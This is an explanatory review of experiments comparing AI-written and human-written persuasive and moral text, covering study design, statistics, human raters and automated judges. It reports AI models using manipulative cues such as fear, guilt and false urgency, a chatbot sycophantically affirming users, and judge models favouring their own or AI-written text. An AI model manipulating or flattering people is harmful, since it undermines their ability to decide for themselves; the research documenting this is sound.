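# How AI-written persuasive and ethical text compares with human-written text

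## What is compared and why the comparison matters

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on large amounts of existing text and write new text in reply to instructions. People use them to draft campaign appeals, fundraising letters, vaccination messages and replies to moral questions. Since about 2022, researchers have been running experiments to see whether readers think the AI text is as good as what people write, and whether it changes as many minds.

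Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) made a typical comparison in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. In late 2022, they asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for messages of about 200 words supporting a total smoking ban in public places. They asked people recruited online for the same, and promised $100 to the most persuasive writer. They used fifty messages from each source. Each of 1,203 American readers rated their support for a ban from 0 to 100, read one text without being told who or what had written it, and rated their support again. For some readers, the text was on an irrelevant topic, such as the history of skiing. Compared with that group, support rose 3.6 points among readers of GPT-3's messages and 3.4 points among readers of the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

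The AI and human messages changed readers' minds about equally. In this experiment and a second one about assault weapons, the researchers also asked readers to describe the unseen authors. Readers thought whoever wrote the AI messages was better informed, more logical and less angry, and whoever wrote the human messages was more inclined to tell stories.

Findings on how AI compares with people at persuasion have changed since 2022. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments from up to May 2025 and found models and people about equally persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations.

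### Four things to measure

A researcher who reports that AI text is "as good as" human text may mean any of four things. The easiest to collect is a quality rating, which is a reader's score for traits such as clarity, reasoning or trustworthiness. Another is perceived persuasiveness, a reader's score for how convincing a text seems, whether or not it changed that reader's mind. These two scores can differ because a text may be clear and pleasant to read but unconvincing.

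Attitude change is the shift in a reader's stated agreement with a claim, compared with people who did not see the text. It can differ from perceived persuasiveness because a reader who already agrees may well find an argument convincing but can hardly agree more. (Bai and colleagues excluded readers who already scored above 95 on the smoking-ban scale.) *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Many readers therefore rate a message highly but keep their old opinion.

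Another outcome is behaviour, meaning what people do afterwards, such as signing a petition, giving money or booking an appointment. Acting takes effort or money that ticking a box on a survey does not, so a text may win people's agreement without getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk with adults in the UK about real petitions, and tracked both support for the petition and completed signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Fifteen data points are too few to rule out a moderate link, but a second experiment, with eight persuasion strategies, did not find one either. In that experiment, supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support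 but the worst of the eight for producing signatures.

One possible reason, based on an exploratory analysis, is that the changes of opinion came mainly from people who had not backed the cause before, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats changes in attitude and behaviour as direct evidence of persuasion and ratings as stand-ins for it. It also distinguishes beliefs about facts from attitudes to policies. Experimenters measure both in much the same way, by asking people how much they agree.

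### How the experiments work

Bai and colleagues randomly assigned each reader a text. This makes the groups alike, on average, in age, politics and everything else, so if one group ends up more supportive of a smoking ban, the texts are the likely reason. The readers of the skiing text were a control group, which goes through the same procedure without the persuasive text. Researchers need a control group because some people change their answer when asked the same question twice, whatever they read in between.

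Studies use different control groups, which affects the size of the effects they report. In the petition experiments, the control group also chatted with an AI, but on a neutral topic. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave their control group information cards that favoured one side. Their results therefore measure a chatbot's effect beyond that of the slanted cards, and will tend to look smaller than effects that other researchers measure against a text on an unrelated topic, such as skiing.

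Blind rating means rating a text without knowing who or what wrote it. If readers do know, their opinion of AI affects their score. Noels and colleagues report that readers often give the same text a lower score when it is labeled as AI-written.

The human baseline, meaning the people or human-written texts with which a study compares the AI, deserves as much attention as the model. In the smoking-ban experiment, the human writers were ordinary members of the public who could earn a bonus, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that professional campaigners might have done better. The model tied with the public in 2022, but that result doesn't show how it would have fared against a political consultant.

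Experiments also differ in format. Some give people a single fixed message to read, while others have them talk with a model that can reply to their objections. Researchers usually report effects for both formats in percentage points (pp). One pp is one unit on a 0 to 100 scale, such as the smoking-ban score, or a difference of one between two percentages. If 30% of a control group sign a petition and 42% of the people who talked to an AI do, the effect is 12 pp.

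### Prompting, fine-tuning and post-training

An AI message depends on the model that produced it and on how people steered that model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Any later training is called post-training. One form is fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on chosen texts, such as a few thousand successful fundraising letters. Developers can also reward the model for outputs that score well on some measure, such as predicted persuasiveness.

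Prompting steers a model through instructions and examples without changing the model itself. Bai and colleagues used a prompt of only two sentences. Anyone with a chatbot can write a prompt, but fine-tuning requires suitable texts, some skill and some computing time. The amount of tuning a model needs before it writes good persuasive text therefore affects who could use it for that purpose.

Studies may screen drafts before readers see them, which means checking the drafts against set criteria and dropping those that fail. The pass rate is the share of drafts that meet the criteria. Sometimes an automated judge, a model that scores texts in place of human raters, does the checking. Whether both the AI and human texts are screened affects what a comparison shows. Comparing the best of many AI drafts with unselected human texts shows what a careful user of AI could achieve, but says little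 about the typical AI draft.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Teachers and doctors routinely change people's minds, and doing so is not wrong in itself. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) makes the usual distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them.

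Akbulut and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, draw finer distinctions. In rational persuasion, as they define it, the persuader is open about their goals, relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the other person free to think the matter over. Manipulation bypasses that person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is a form of manipulation in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief. They treat coercion separately because it works by forcibly narrowing a person's options.

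Their version seems better than Simon's on one point, because it allows for manipulation without a lie. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of an AI that guilt-trips someone into donating to a charity, where every sentence of the appeal might be true. The same paper also includes an objection to defining manipulation as bypassing reason, because charm and peer pressure can be manipulative but do not seem to bypass it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats manipulation as most dangerous when its targets do not fully notice it, though a person can notice a guilt trip and still donate.

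Rational persuasion and manipulation are harder to tell apart in actual texts. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points to the selective use of facts, where there may be no sharp boundary. A reader can check every claim in a one-sided message and still not learn which facts the writer left out. The smoking-ban messages were one-sided by design, as nearly all persuasive messages are, and people or models told to change an opinion will probably mix honest reasons with other methods. Definitions also vary. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses "persuasion" for both the rational and the manipulative kind, while some philosophers reserve the word for the rational kind. Experimenters mostly use it in the broad sense.

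Nobody can tell from an attitude score alone which kind of persuasion took place. Akbulut and colleagues therefore counted manipulative cues separately from their effects. In experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, they had Google's Gemini 3 Pro argue for one side while keeping its goal hidden. An automated judge searched the model's replies on public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told the model to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive.

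Yet on public policy, the more manipulative version had no detectably greater effect on people's beliefs or actions, though in finance it did strengthen the existing views of more people. A model that manipulates often may therefore persuade no better than one that seldom does. The researchers consider attempted manipulation a harm in itself because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide, and they treat any bad result as a further harm. Honest persuasion can also end badly, for instance when the audience lacks important information.

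### Persuasive text and ethical text

Persuasive text argues for a position chosen before the writing began. Ethical text is writing about right and wrong: a judgement on whether an act was acceptable, advice to someone facing a moral choice, or a philosophical argument. "Ethical" here describes the subject, so an ethical text can still be dishonest or harmful.

Persuasive and ethical writing overlap. Philosophers usually want to convince their readers, and a policy message can also change moral opinions. Bai and colleagues asked people how ethical a smoking ban and an assault weapons ban seemed. Those who had read a persuasive message gave scores about three points higher than the control group did, whether a model or a person had written the message.

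Still, measures of persuasion only partly suit ethical advice. A fundraiser wants readers to donate and can count how many do. Someone who asks whether to report a friend for cheating wants help thinking it through, and the advice would not be better if it moved every reader to the same side. Researchers therefore rely on ratings of whether the advice seems thoughtful, fair or trustworthy. Raters judge partly by their own moral views because there are no agreed right answers, so a high score may mean that the advice was sound or only that the raters agreed with it.

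### Who needs the answer

People who assess the risk of misuse want to know what AI adds to what a scammer or a propaganda office can already do with human staff. Even AI that only matches human writers matters to them because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in their work on expert persuaders, a shortage of human workers has long limited such operations, and AI would help remove that limit. Effects on readers' attitudes and behaviour matter far more here than readers' ratings of the writing, because well-written propaganda does little damage if nobody believes it or acts on it. Regulators also need evidence about effects because, according to Akbulut and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative AI practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

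Charities and health bodies hope the same experiments will show a large effect. Researchers have already tested language models on vaccination appeals, messages to help people stop smoking, and requests for donations. These organisations mostly care about whether a text changes behaviour, but they also have to care about its quality because their names go on it. An appeal that raises more money this month by making donors feel guilty may not be worth using if they resent it later.

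Developers have to make decisions about manipulation before the public has used a model, so they can rely only on what the model writes in tests and what paid participants think and do afterwards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all referred to manipulation, or to something close to it, in documents about their models. Akbulut and colleagues used the methods described above to produce the manipulation results in Google's model card for Gemini 3, the document Google published about the model.

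## Choosing what to measure and who does the rating

### Scores and paired comparisons

The simplest way to compare AI and human texts is to have readers score each one separately, for example from 1 to 7 for how convincing it is. Each reader needs to see only one text, and the averages show whether readers found the texts convincing. But people use scales differently, so one reader's 5 may be another's 3. Most scores also bunch near the top when all the texts are competent.

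In a paired comparison, the reader sees two texts and picks one. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, used this method to build Persuasive-Pairs, a collection of 2,697 short texts, each paired with a language model's rewrite. The originals came from news, clickbait, presidential debates, online arguments and conversations about giving to charity. The researchers instructed the models to make half of the texts sound more persuasive and the other half less. Three people judged each pair, choosing which text used more persuasive language and whether it used marginally, moderately or heavily more, with no option to call a tie. The researchers reasoned that people find it much easier to compare two texts than to sort one into fine categories of rhetoric.

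A paired comparison can't show whether the preferred text was good or only better than a weak one. Pauli and colleagues converted raters' answers to numbers from −3 to 3, so an average near zero could mean either that the raters saw little difference or that they disagreed strongly about which text was better.

Scoring arguments separately and comparing them head-to-head sometimes give different winners. *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) tested an AI system that plans an argument around what its readers probably believe. On one set of topics, an automated judge rated the system's arguments 4.26 out of 5 for persuasiveness, and rated those from a simpler method, which drafts a plan and then writes, 4.29. In head-to-head comparisons among five methods, however, the system won 58% of the time and the simpler method 18%. Hu's explanation is that scores for separate qualities miss how well an argument works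 as a whole.

With either method, researchers need to know how far the raters agree. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If raters disagree on 20% of pairs and random answers would disagree on 50%, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. On an ordered scale, large disagreements count for more than small ones.

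Alpha for Persuasive-Pairs was 0.61, which is good for such a subjective question, but it took effort to achieve. The researchers recruited people with degrees in the arts or humanities, gave them practice examples, and had 15.9% of the annotations redone because raters failed checks or agreed too little with one another. Redoing annotations because of disagreement will itself raise alpha somewhat.

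In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), online workers made paired judgements of 22 debaters. Their agreement was low (alpha = 0.188), but the overall ranking of the debaters was stable. Averaging tends to cancel out raters' individual quirks. If the typical correlation between two raters is 0.19, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.4 and the average of twenty about 0.8, where 1 would mean no random error at all. Low agreement is therefore a reason to use more raters, though more raters won't help if they all make the same mistake, such as taking confidence for accuracy.

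### Ratings and changes of mind

Ratings are easy to collect because one person can rate several texts and the researcher doesn't need a control group. But ratings may not show which text changes more people's minds.

The correlation of 0.41 in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* was measured across readers, not messages, so it doesn't settle this. If supporters of a smoking ban rated every anti-smoking text highly and opponents rated every one low, ratings and attitudes would correlate strongly even if none of the texts changed anyone's mind. Someone choosing between two messages needs to know whether the one with the higher average rating also has the larger effect. In 151 comparisons where researchers had both kinds of data, it did 58% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

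Some evidence, however, suggests that ratings do predict later effects. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites work by Ma and colleagues on vaping-prevention ads, in which the ads that people first rated as more persuasive left them less susceptible to vaping much later. Ratings are probably good enough for discarding weak drafts, but they are a poor way to compare AI and human writers when the difference between them is small.

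A text's effect on attitudes, measured against a control group, is:

effect = mean of the treated group − mean of the control group

The AI's advantage is then the difference between two such effects:

AI advantage = (AI mean − control mean) − (human mean − control mean)

In Bai and colleagues' smoking-ban experiment, the difference between the AI and human effects was 3.6 − 3.4 = 0.2 points. Both effects used the same control group, so its mean cancels out, leaving the AI mean minus the human mean. The control group is still necessary to distinguish two effective texts from two useless ones. When the AI and human results come from separate experiments, each with its own control group, the control means do not cancel, and their random error makes the comparison less certain.

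Finding a statistically significant effect for AI text but not for human text also doesn't show that AI is better. An AI effect of 3 points may just reach significance while a human effect of 2.8 points just misses it, even though the two are practically the same.

Studies use different scales, so reviewers often convert results into a standardised effect size. Hedges' g is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread, with a small correction:

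g = [1 − 3/(4N − 9)] × (difference between means ÷ pooled standard deviation)

N is the total number of people in the two groups, and "pooled" means that the standard deviation combines the spread within each group. The correction matters only in small studies, because it multiplies the result by 0.98 with 40 people and by almost exactly 1 with several hundred. Cohen's d, which many papers report, is the same measure without the correction.

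A shift of 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale gives a g of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 25, but 0.33 if people's opinions vary less and the standard deviation is 15. A larger g can therefore come from a more uniform audience as well as from a more persuasive text.

### How many people a test needs

Opinions differ much more from person to person than a single text is likely to shift them. To find a small effect, researchers need enough people for these differences to average out. They usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, meaning a "significant" result when there is no real difference, and aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of people required is then:

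people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × standard deviation² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With a standard deviation of 25 and a difference of 5 pp, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 25, or about 390 people in each group. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting half the difference takes four times as many people.

Asking people for their opinions before they read the text can cut these numbers a lot. Much of the variation in final answers already exists at that point, and a statistical model that includes the earlier answers removes that part. The required number is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the answers before and after reading.

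| Difference to detect | No adjustment | Adjusted, r = 0.7 | Adjusted, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pp | 390 per group | 200 per group | 75 per group |
| 2 pp | 2,450 per group | 1,250 per group | 470 per group |
| 1 pp | 9,800 per group | 5,000 per group | 1,860 per group |

Subtracting each person's first answer from the second also reduces noise when the two are closely related, though never more than the adjustment does. If r is below 0.5, subtraction adds noise. However, asking first may reveal what the experiment is about, and people may stick to an answer they have just given.

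Many studies that reported a tie may have been too small to detect a small difference. Bai and colleagues had 1,203 readers in three groups. If the standard deviation was about 25, groups of 400 could reliably detect a gap of 5 points between AI and human texts without adjustment, or about 2 points with very good adjustment. The study could easily have missed a real advantage of 1 point. Researchers who want to claim that AI and human texts are equally persuasive should say in advance how large a gap would matter, then show that the plausible range of results excludes a gap that large.

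The number of texts matters as well as the number of readers. If ten thousand people read one AI text and one human text, researchers could tell very precisely which of those two was better, but they would learn little about AI and human writing in general.

### Attitudes and actions

Attitude surveys are easy to run and work for almost any topic. A researcher can ask about nuclear policy or animal welfare without having to find an action for participants to take. Measuring actions is harder, but it sometimes changes the conclusion.

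Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before answering, some discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and some had no chat. The researchers told people truthfully which kind of adviser they had, so the test was not blind. After exclusions, the study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

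People rated the AI as more rational (d = 0.98) and more trustworthy (d = 0.92) than human advisers, and its advice as more convincing (d = 0.91) and of higher quality (d = 0.89). These differences are large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.9 puts the average rating for the AI above about 82% of the ratings for human advisers. Yet people who got the AI's advice did not donate more. Donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

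The conversations suggest some reasons. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human advisers only 65, so people may have been rewarding effort. The AI was also more sycophantic, meaning inclined to agree with and reassure the person. 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was doing, compared with 47% of the humans. When advisers suggested an amount, the averages were almost the same, £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. But when the researchers put the decision to the model directly, with no conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 tries. It seems to have moved towards its users' views when it talked with them.

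Neither kind of adviser was told to raise donations, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can't raise them. Hackenburg and colleagues had both an AI and professional canvassers try to raise donations, and found that people gave 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus after talking with the AI.

The experiment was also fairly small. Its figures imply a standard deviation of about £24 and just under 150 people in each advice group, enough to detect a difference of about £8 between AI and human advice. People in both advice groups had named an amount before the chat, and the reported statistics imply a correlation of about 0.83 between that amount and their final decision. Adjusting for the initial amount cuts the required sample by more than two thirds and lowers the detectable difference to a little over £4. People who received no advice never gave an initial amount, so comparisons with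 them cannot be adjusted this way. Maier and colleagues calculated that the data were about five times as probable if AI and human advice had the same effect as if they did not, but only 2.4 times as probable if AI advice had the same effect as no advice. A large effect is unlikely, but one of a few pounds remains possible.

In the petition study, which the UK AI Security Institute helped to run, persuasive AI had a large effect on people's actions but only a small one on their attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 14,779 adults and counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. In the first experiment, people who talked with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group. In the second, which used newer models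 and other strategies, the difference was 19.7 points, but support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

The effects on some other actions were smaller. People in the first experiment gave 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus to the organisation. They also made about two more clicks, out of a possible 100, on a button that raised money for it, but this effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

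Neither experiment showed a clear link between effects on attitudes and effects on signing. In the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. In both experiments, how much people said they had learned from the conversation predicted the effect on attitudes very well (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but not the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that studies of attitudes may give a misleading picture of what AI can get people to do.

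That may be too strong. All eight strategies increased signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 pp, and with about 1,000 people for each strategy, each figure is uncertain by roughly 3 or 4 pp either way. When the true differences are this small, random error can hide a real correlation. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), which draws on a much larger body of evidence from before AI, compared 22 ways of varying a message using 317 studies. It found that their relative effectiveness was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Both findings can be true if attitudes are a fair guide to which broad kinds of message work but a bad guide to which of several good AI strategies works best.

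Measuring actions takes more participants than measuring attitudes. A person either signs a petition or doesn't, and yes-or-no outcomes vary a lot compared with the effects researchers look for. If 30% of a control group sign, detecting a rise to 35% takes about 1,370 people per group, against 390 for a 5 pp shift on the attitude scale. Researchers also have no earlier signature to adjust for, although adjusting for prior support for the cause helps, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Most experiments measure actions that take little effort, such as signing a petition, and the results may not carry over to getting vaccinated or changing one's diet.

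### Human raters and automated judges

Who should rate a text depends on its purpose. A sample of the public is the obvious choice for rating an appeal to the general public, though experts in rhetoric may notice tricks that ordinary readers miss. Readers may like moral advice that flatters them, while people trained in ethics are more likely to notice what it leaves out. Both groups have their own opinions, and Hu points out that on a controversial topic, raters can easily mistake an argument they already agree with for a persuasive one.

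Human raters are also slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a language model as the judge. A model can score thousands of texts in an afternoon, and researchers can use it on material that would be unethical to try on people, such as scams, but how far they can trust its ratings depends on the question.

Automated judges do fairly well when experts have broken the question into small parts. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas. Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for it, each covering one thing that a good answer should include or avoid. To check the automated judges, two experts independently marked which criteria three AI models' answers met on 100 of the dilemmas. The experts agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (kappa works much like alpha, for two raters). The researchers then compared each judge's marks with those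 of one expert, picked at random, using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a judge misses a criterion the answer met or credits one the answer didn't.

The best judge, GPT-5, scored 77.5, and GPT-oss-120b scored 76.3. These are conservative figures because each is the judge's lowest score across several types of answer. They are not on the same scale as kappa, and even an excellent judge would lose points wherever the two experts disagreed. The researchers chose GPT-oss-120b because it cost $1.91 to run, compared with $156.12 for GPT-5. They also had experts write good answers that reached opposite conclusions about the same dilemmas. The judge gave the two sets nearly equal scores, 0.53 and 0.55, which suggests that it was not just favoring a particular conclusion.

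Automated judges can also predict fairly well what readers will think of an argument. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people compared the quality of arguments, and the automated judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time. It usually matched the group at least as well as an individual rater did. But the study covered only one topic and didn't measure whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

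Predicting changes of mind seems harder. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people state an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. They asked eight models whether each reply would have done so. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, with GPT-5.5 doing best. The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters.

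Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since a human bystander might also struggle to guess how a stranger reacted to a reply. But the models' mistakes were systematic. Replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade the human authors, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

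The evidence is mixed. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) also compared a judge's scores with recorded changes of view in debates, and found that replies that had changed someone's view tended to score higher. It measured how well the judge's graded scores separated these replies from the others, which is an easier test than giving a correct yes or no each time. Anthropic researchers tried to automate their own persuasion experiment in 2024 and reported that models' scores did not correlate well with human judgements, according to a passage from their study quoted in the blog post *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*.

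In Hu's work on ARGUS, human raters and an automated judge picked the same winner for different reasons. Three people ranked five arguments on each of 30 topics without knowing which method had produced them. ARGUS came first, as it had with the automated judge. This is reassuring, because ARGUS improves its drafts using a model's scores and could have produced arguments that only models rate highly. In their comments, though, the raters praised analogies and vivid storytelling, and called one method's arguments "correct but rigid". The automated judge gave more weight to complete structure, explicit reasoning and the amount of evidence. With three raters and 30 topics, the test is too small to show how often these differences would lead to a different winner. It also didn't measure whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Hu used a model to simulate a sceptical reader instead, and left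 the comparison with real readers for later.

Even automated tests that are all meant to measure persuasion can rank the same models differently. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models. In one test the model tried to talk a simulated person into eating less meat, in another it played a con artist asking for money, and in a third it rewrote texts, which a program trained on Persuasive-Pairs then scored. The average correlation between the tests' rankings was only 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one test, and one of them, Claude Fable 5.1, came first on two and last on another.

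Refusals were part of the reason. A model that declined to play a con artist scored zero, as if it had tried and failed, and this lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. Such a score mixes how well a model can persuade with how willing it is to persuade. That may be the right measure of what a model will do for an ordinary user, but it is misleading as a measure of what the model could do if a determined user got round its refusals.

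Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute regard randomised experiments with people as the gold standard for measuring persuasion. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about studies with almost 100,000 participants, they accept that an automated test can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies. But they say that whether those arguments work depends on who is reading and what that person already thought.

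### Biases of automated judges

An AI judge may not be neutral between AI and human writers. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had models choose between human-written descriptions of products and research papers and descriptions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly preferred the AI versions, and did so more often than human assistants who made the same choices blind. The comparison with people is needed because the AI descriptions might simply have been better.

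AI judges may also favour their own writing in particular. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Neither the quality of the answers nor knowledge of which model had written them explained the difference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (October 2026) re-examined the results of the 2024 study and found no detectable preference for a model's own text beyond a general preference for AI writing.

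The two results come from different tasks, and both could be right. For a comparison of AI with human writers, a general bias toward AI text is a bigger problem than self-preference. A researcher can avoid self-preference by using a judge model from another company, but that model may still rate AI text higher than people do.

Length is another well-known source of bias. Studies from around 2023 found that judges rewarded longer answers, but *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on a standard set of questions and found almost no effect of length in any of them. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of the five judges preferred answers with added padding, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter version. Neither study was about persuasion, so researchers still need to check their own judge on their own kind of text.

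Some tests correct for length. One version of *MOREBENCH*, for example, scales a model's score down as its answers get longer, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. With persuasive text, such a correction could penalize part of what makes it persuasive. Longer replies were more likely to change people's minds in the forum data that Chen and colleagues used, and length was the strongest predictor of success for both the human authors and the models. Pauli and colleagues instead asked the models to keep each rewrite about as long as the original, but the models still tended to write a bit more when told to be persuasive and less when told to tone a text down.

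## Producing the texts and screening them before the test

A language model can write very different texts from the same prompt, so a test's result depends partly on which drafts researchers use. In *Working with AI to persuade*, Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to persuade someone to get a coronavirus vaccine. One reply was a fluent appeal about protecting other people and being able to travel again. Another told readers to take what they had learned from "the vaccine insert" to their doctor, which gives no reason to get vaccinated.

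Many studies therefore screen their drafts. How they do it can decide whether the AI or the human writers come out ahead.

### From drafts to test texts

To screen texts, researchers first give the model and the human writers the same instructions and collect several drafts on each topic, more than the test needs. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, did this with social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 and 16 people with training in behavioural science worked from the same brief, with a limit of 280 characters. For each charity and audience, the researchers collected two posts from each source and showed each reader one of them at random.

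Once the drafts are written, a program can check their length, but a person usually has to judge whether each one is on topic and argues the assigned side, since a text can discuss vaccines without urging anyone to get vaccinated. Checking accuracy takes longest because someone has to look up each factual claim.

Researchers also have to find refusals, and searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" misses some of them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found an automated judge more reliable than keywords. The researchers ran the judge twice on each reply and treated the reply as a refusal if either run classified it as one.

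Two people should apply the criteria separately, at least to a sample, to see whether they agree. They may disagree when the criteria are about moral reasoning. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, planned to sort models' answers to moral dilemmas by the kind of reasoning the models used. The raters' kappa was only 0.41 on one criterion and 0.37 on the other, both below the minimum Powdthavee had set in advance, so the planned test did not go ahead.

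The researchers should record every rejected draft and the reason for rejecting it. Otherwise nobody can tell whether 20 AI texts came from 22 drafts or from 200. Karinshak and colleagues recommend keeping the prompts, the model's settings and all of its outputs. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard form for such details. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) includes a completed copy, with an item on how much human oversight there was and who provided it.

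Finally, the researchers choose at random among the drafts that passed screening. If they choose their favourites instead, the test measures their own taste as well as the model's writing.

### Pass rates

The pass rate determines how many drafts a study needs:

drafts needed = texts needed ÷ pass rate

If 40% of drafts pass screening, researchers need an average of 50 drafts (20 ÷ 0.4) to get 20 usable texts. But 50 drafts will yield fewer than 20 about 45% of the time. To be 95% sure of getting 20, the researchers need about 65 drafts, and more if each text must be on a different topic. With three drafts per topic, the chance that all three fail is 0.6³, or 22%, so about four topics out of 20 would have no usable text.

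A user can estimate from the pass rate how much they will have to read and discard. The rate applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt, topic and criteria, and a researcher can raise it by relaxing the criteria. It also doesn't measure how good the surviving texts are, because a model could pass every check with dull, correct messages that change nobody's mind.

### GPT-3's vaccination messages

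Karinshak and colleagues checked GPT-3's messages against three criteria. A message counted as accurate if its facts were correct enough to publish without edits or if it contained only opinion. It was relevant if it was about COVID-19 vaccination. It counted as an attempt to persuade if a reasonable reader would see that it was promoting vaccination or another desirable health behaviour.

The researchers tried prompts with no examples, a prompt containing two sample messages, and a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had developed to follow instructions better.

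| Method | Drafts | Accurate | Relevant | Met all three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 30 | 73.3% | 40.0% | 4 (13.3%) |
| Two examples | 52 | 57.7% | 88.5% | 16 (30.8%) |
| Instruction-following version, no examples | 10 | 40.0% | 80.0% | 2 (20.0%) |

Adding examples more than doubled the share of relevant messages, but accuracy fell. GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, before COVID-19, and the researchers found more errors in messages that gave specific facts about the disease. Without examples, GPT-3 often wrote short, casual messages, such as a single sentence saying that a vaccine could save your life. Vague messages like this tend to do better on an accuracy check because they contain few details that could be wrong.

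The pass rates are rough estimates. Thirteen of the 52 messages written with examples broke off because they reached the length limit. Excluding them raises that group's pass rate from 31% to 41%. The instruction-following version produced only ten drafts, so its true pass rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

Of the 92 drafts, 22 passed. The researchers picked ten of these to represent the AI's best work and compared them with ten messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. Each of 852 people rated one message without being told its source. The researchers had expected the CDC's messages to do better, but GPT-3's scored higher for argument strength, perceived effectiveness and readers' attitudes to vaccination afterwards.

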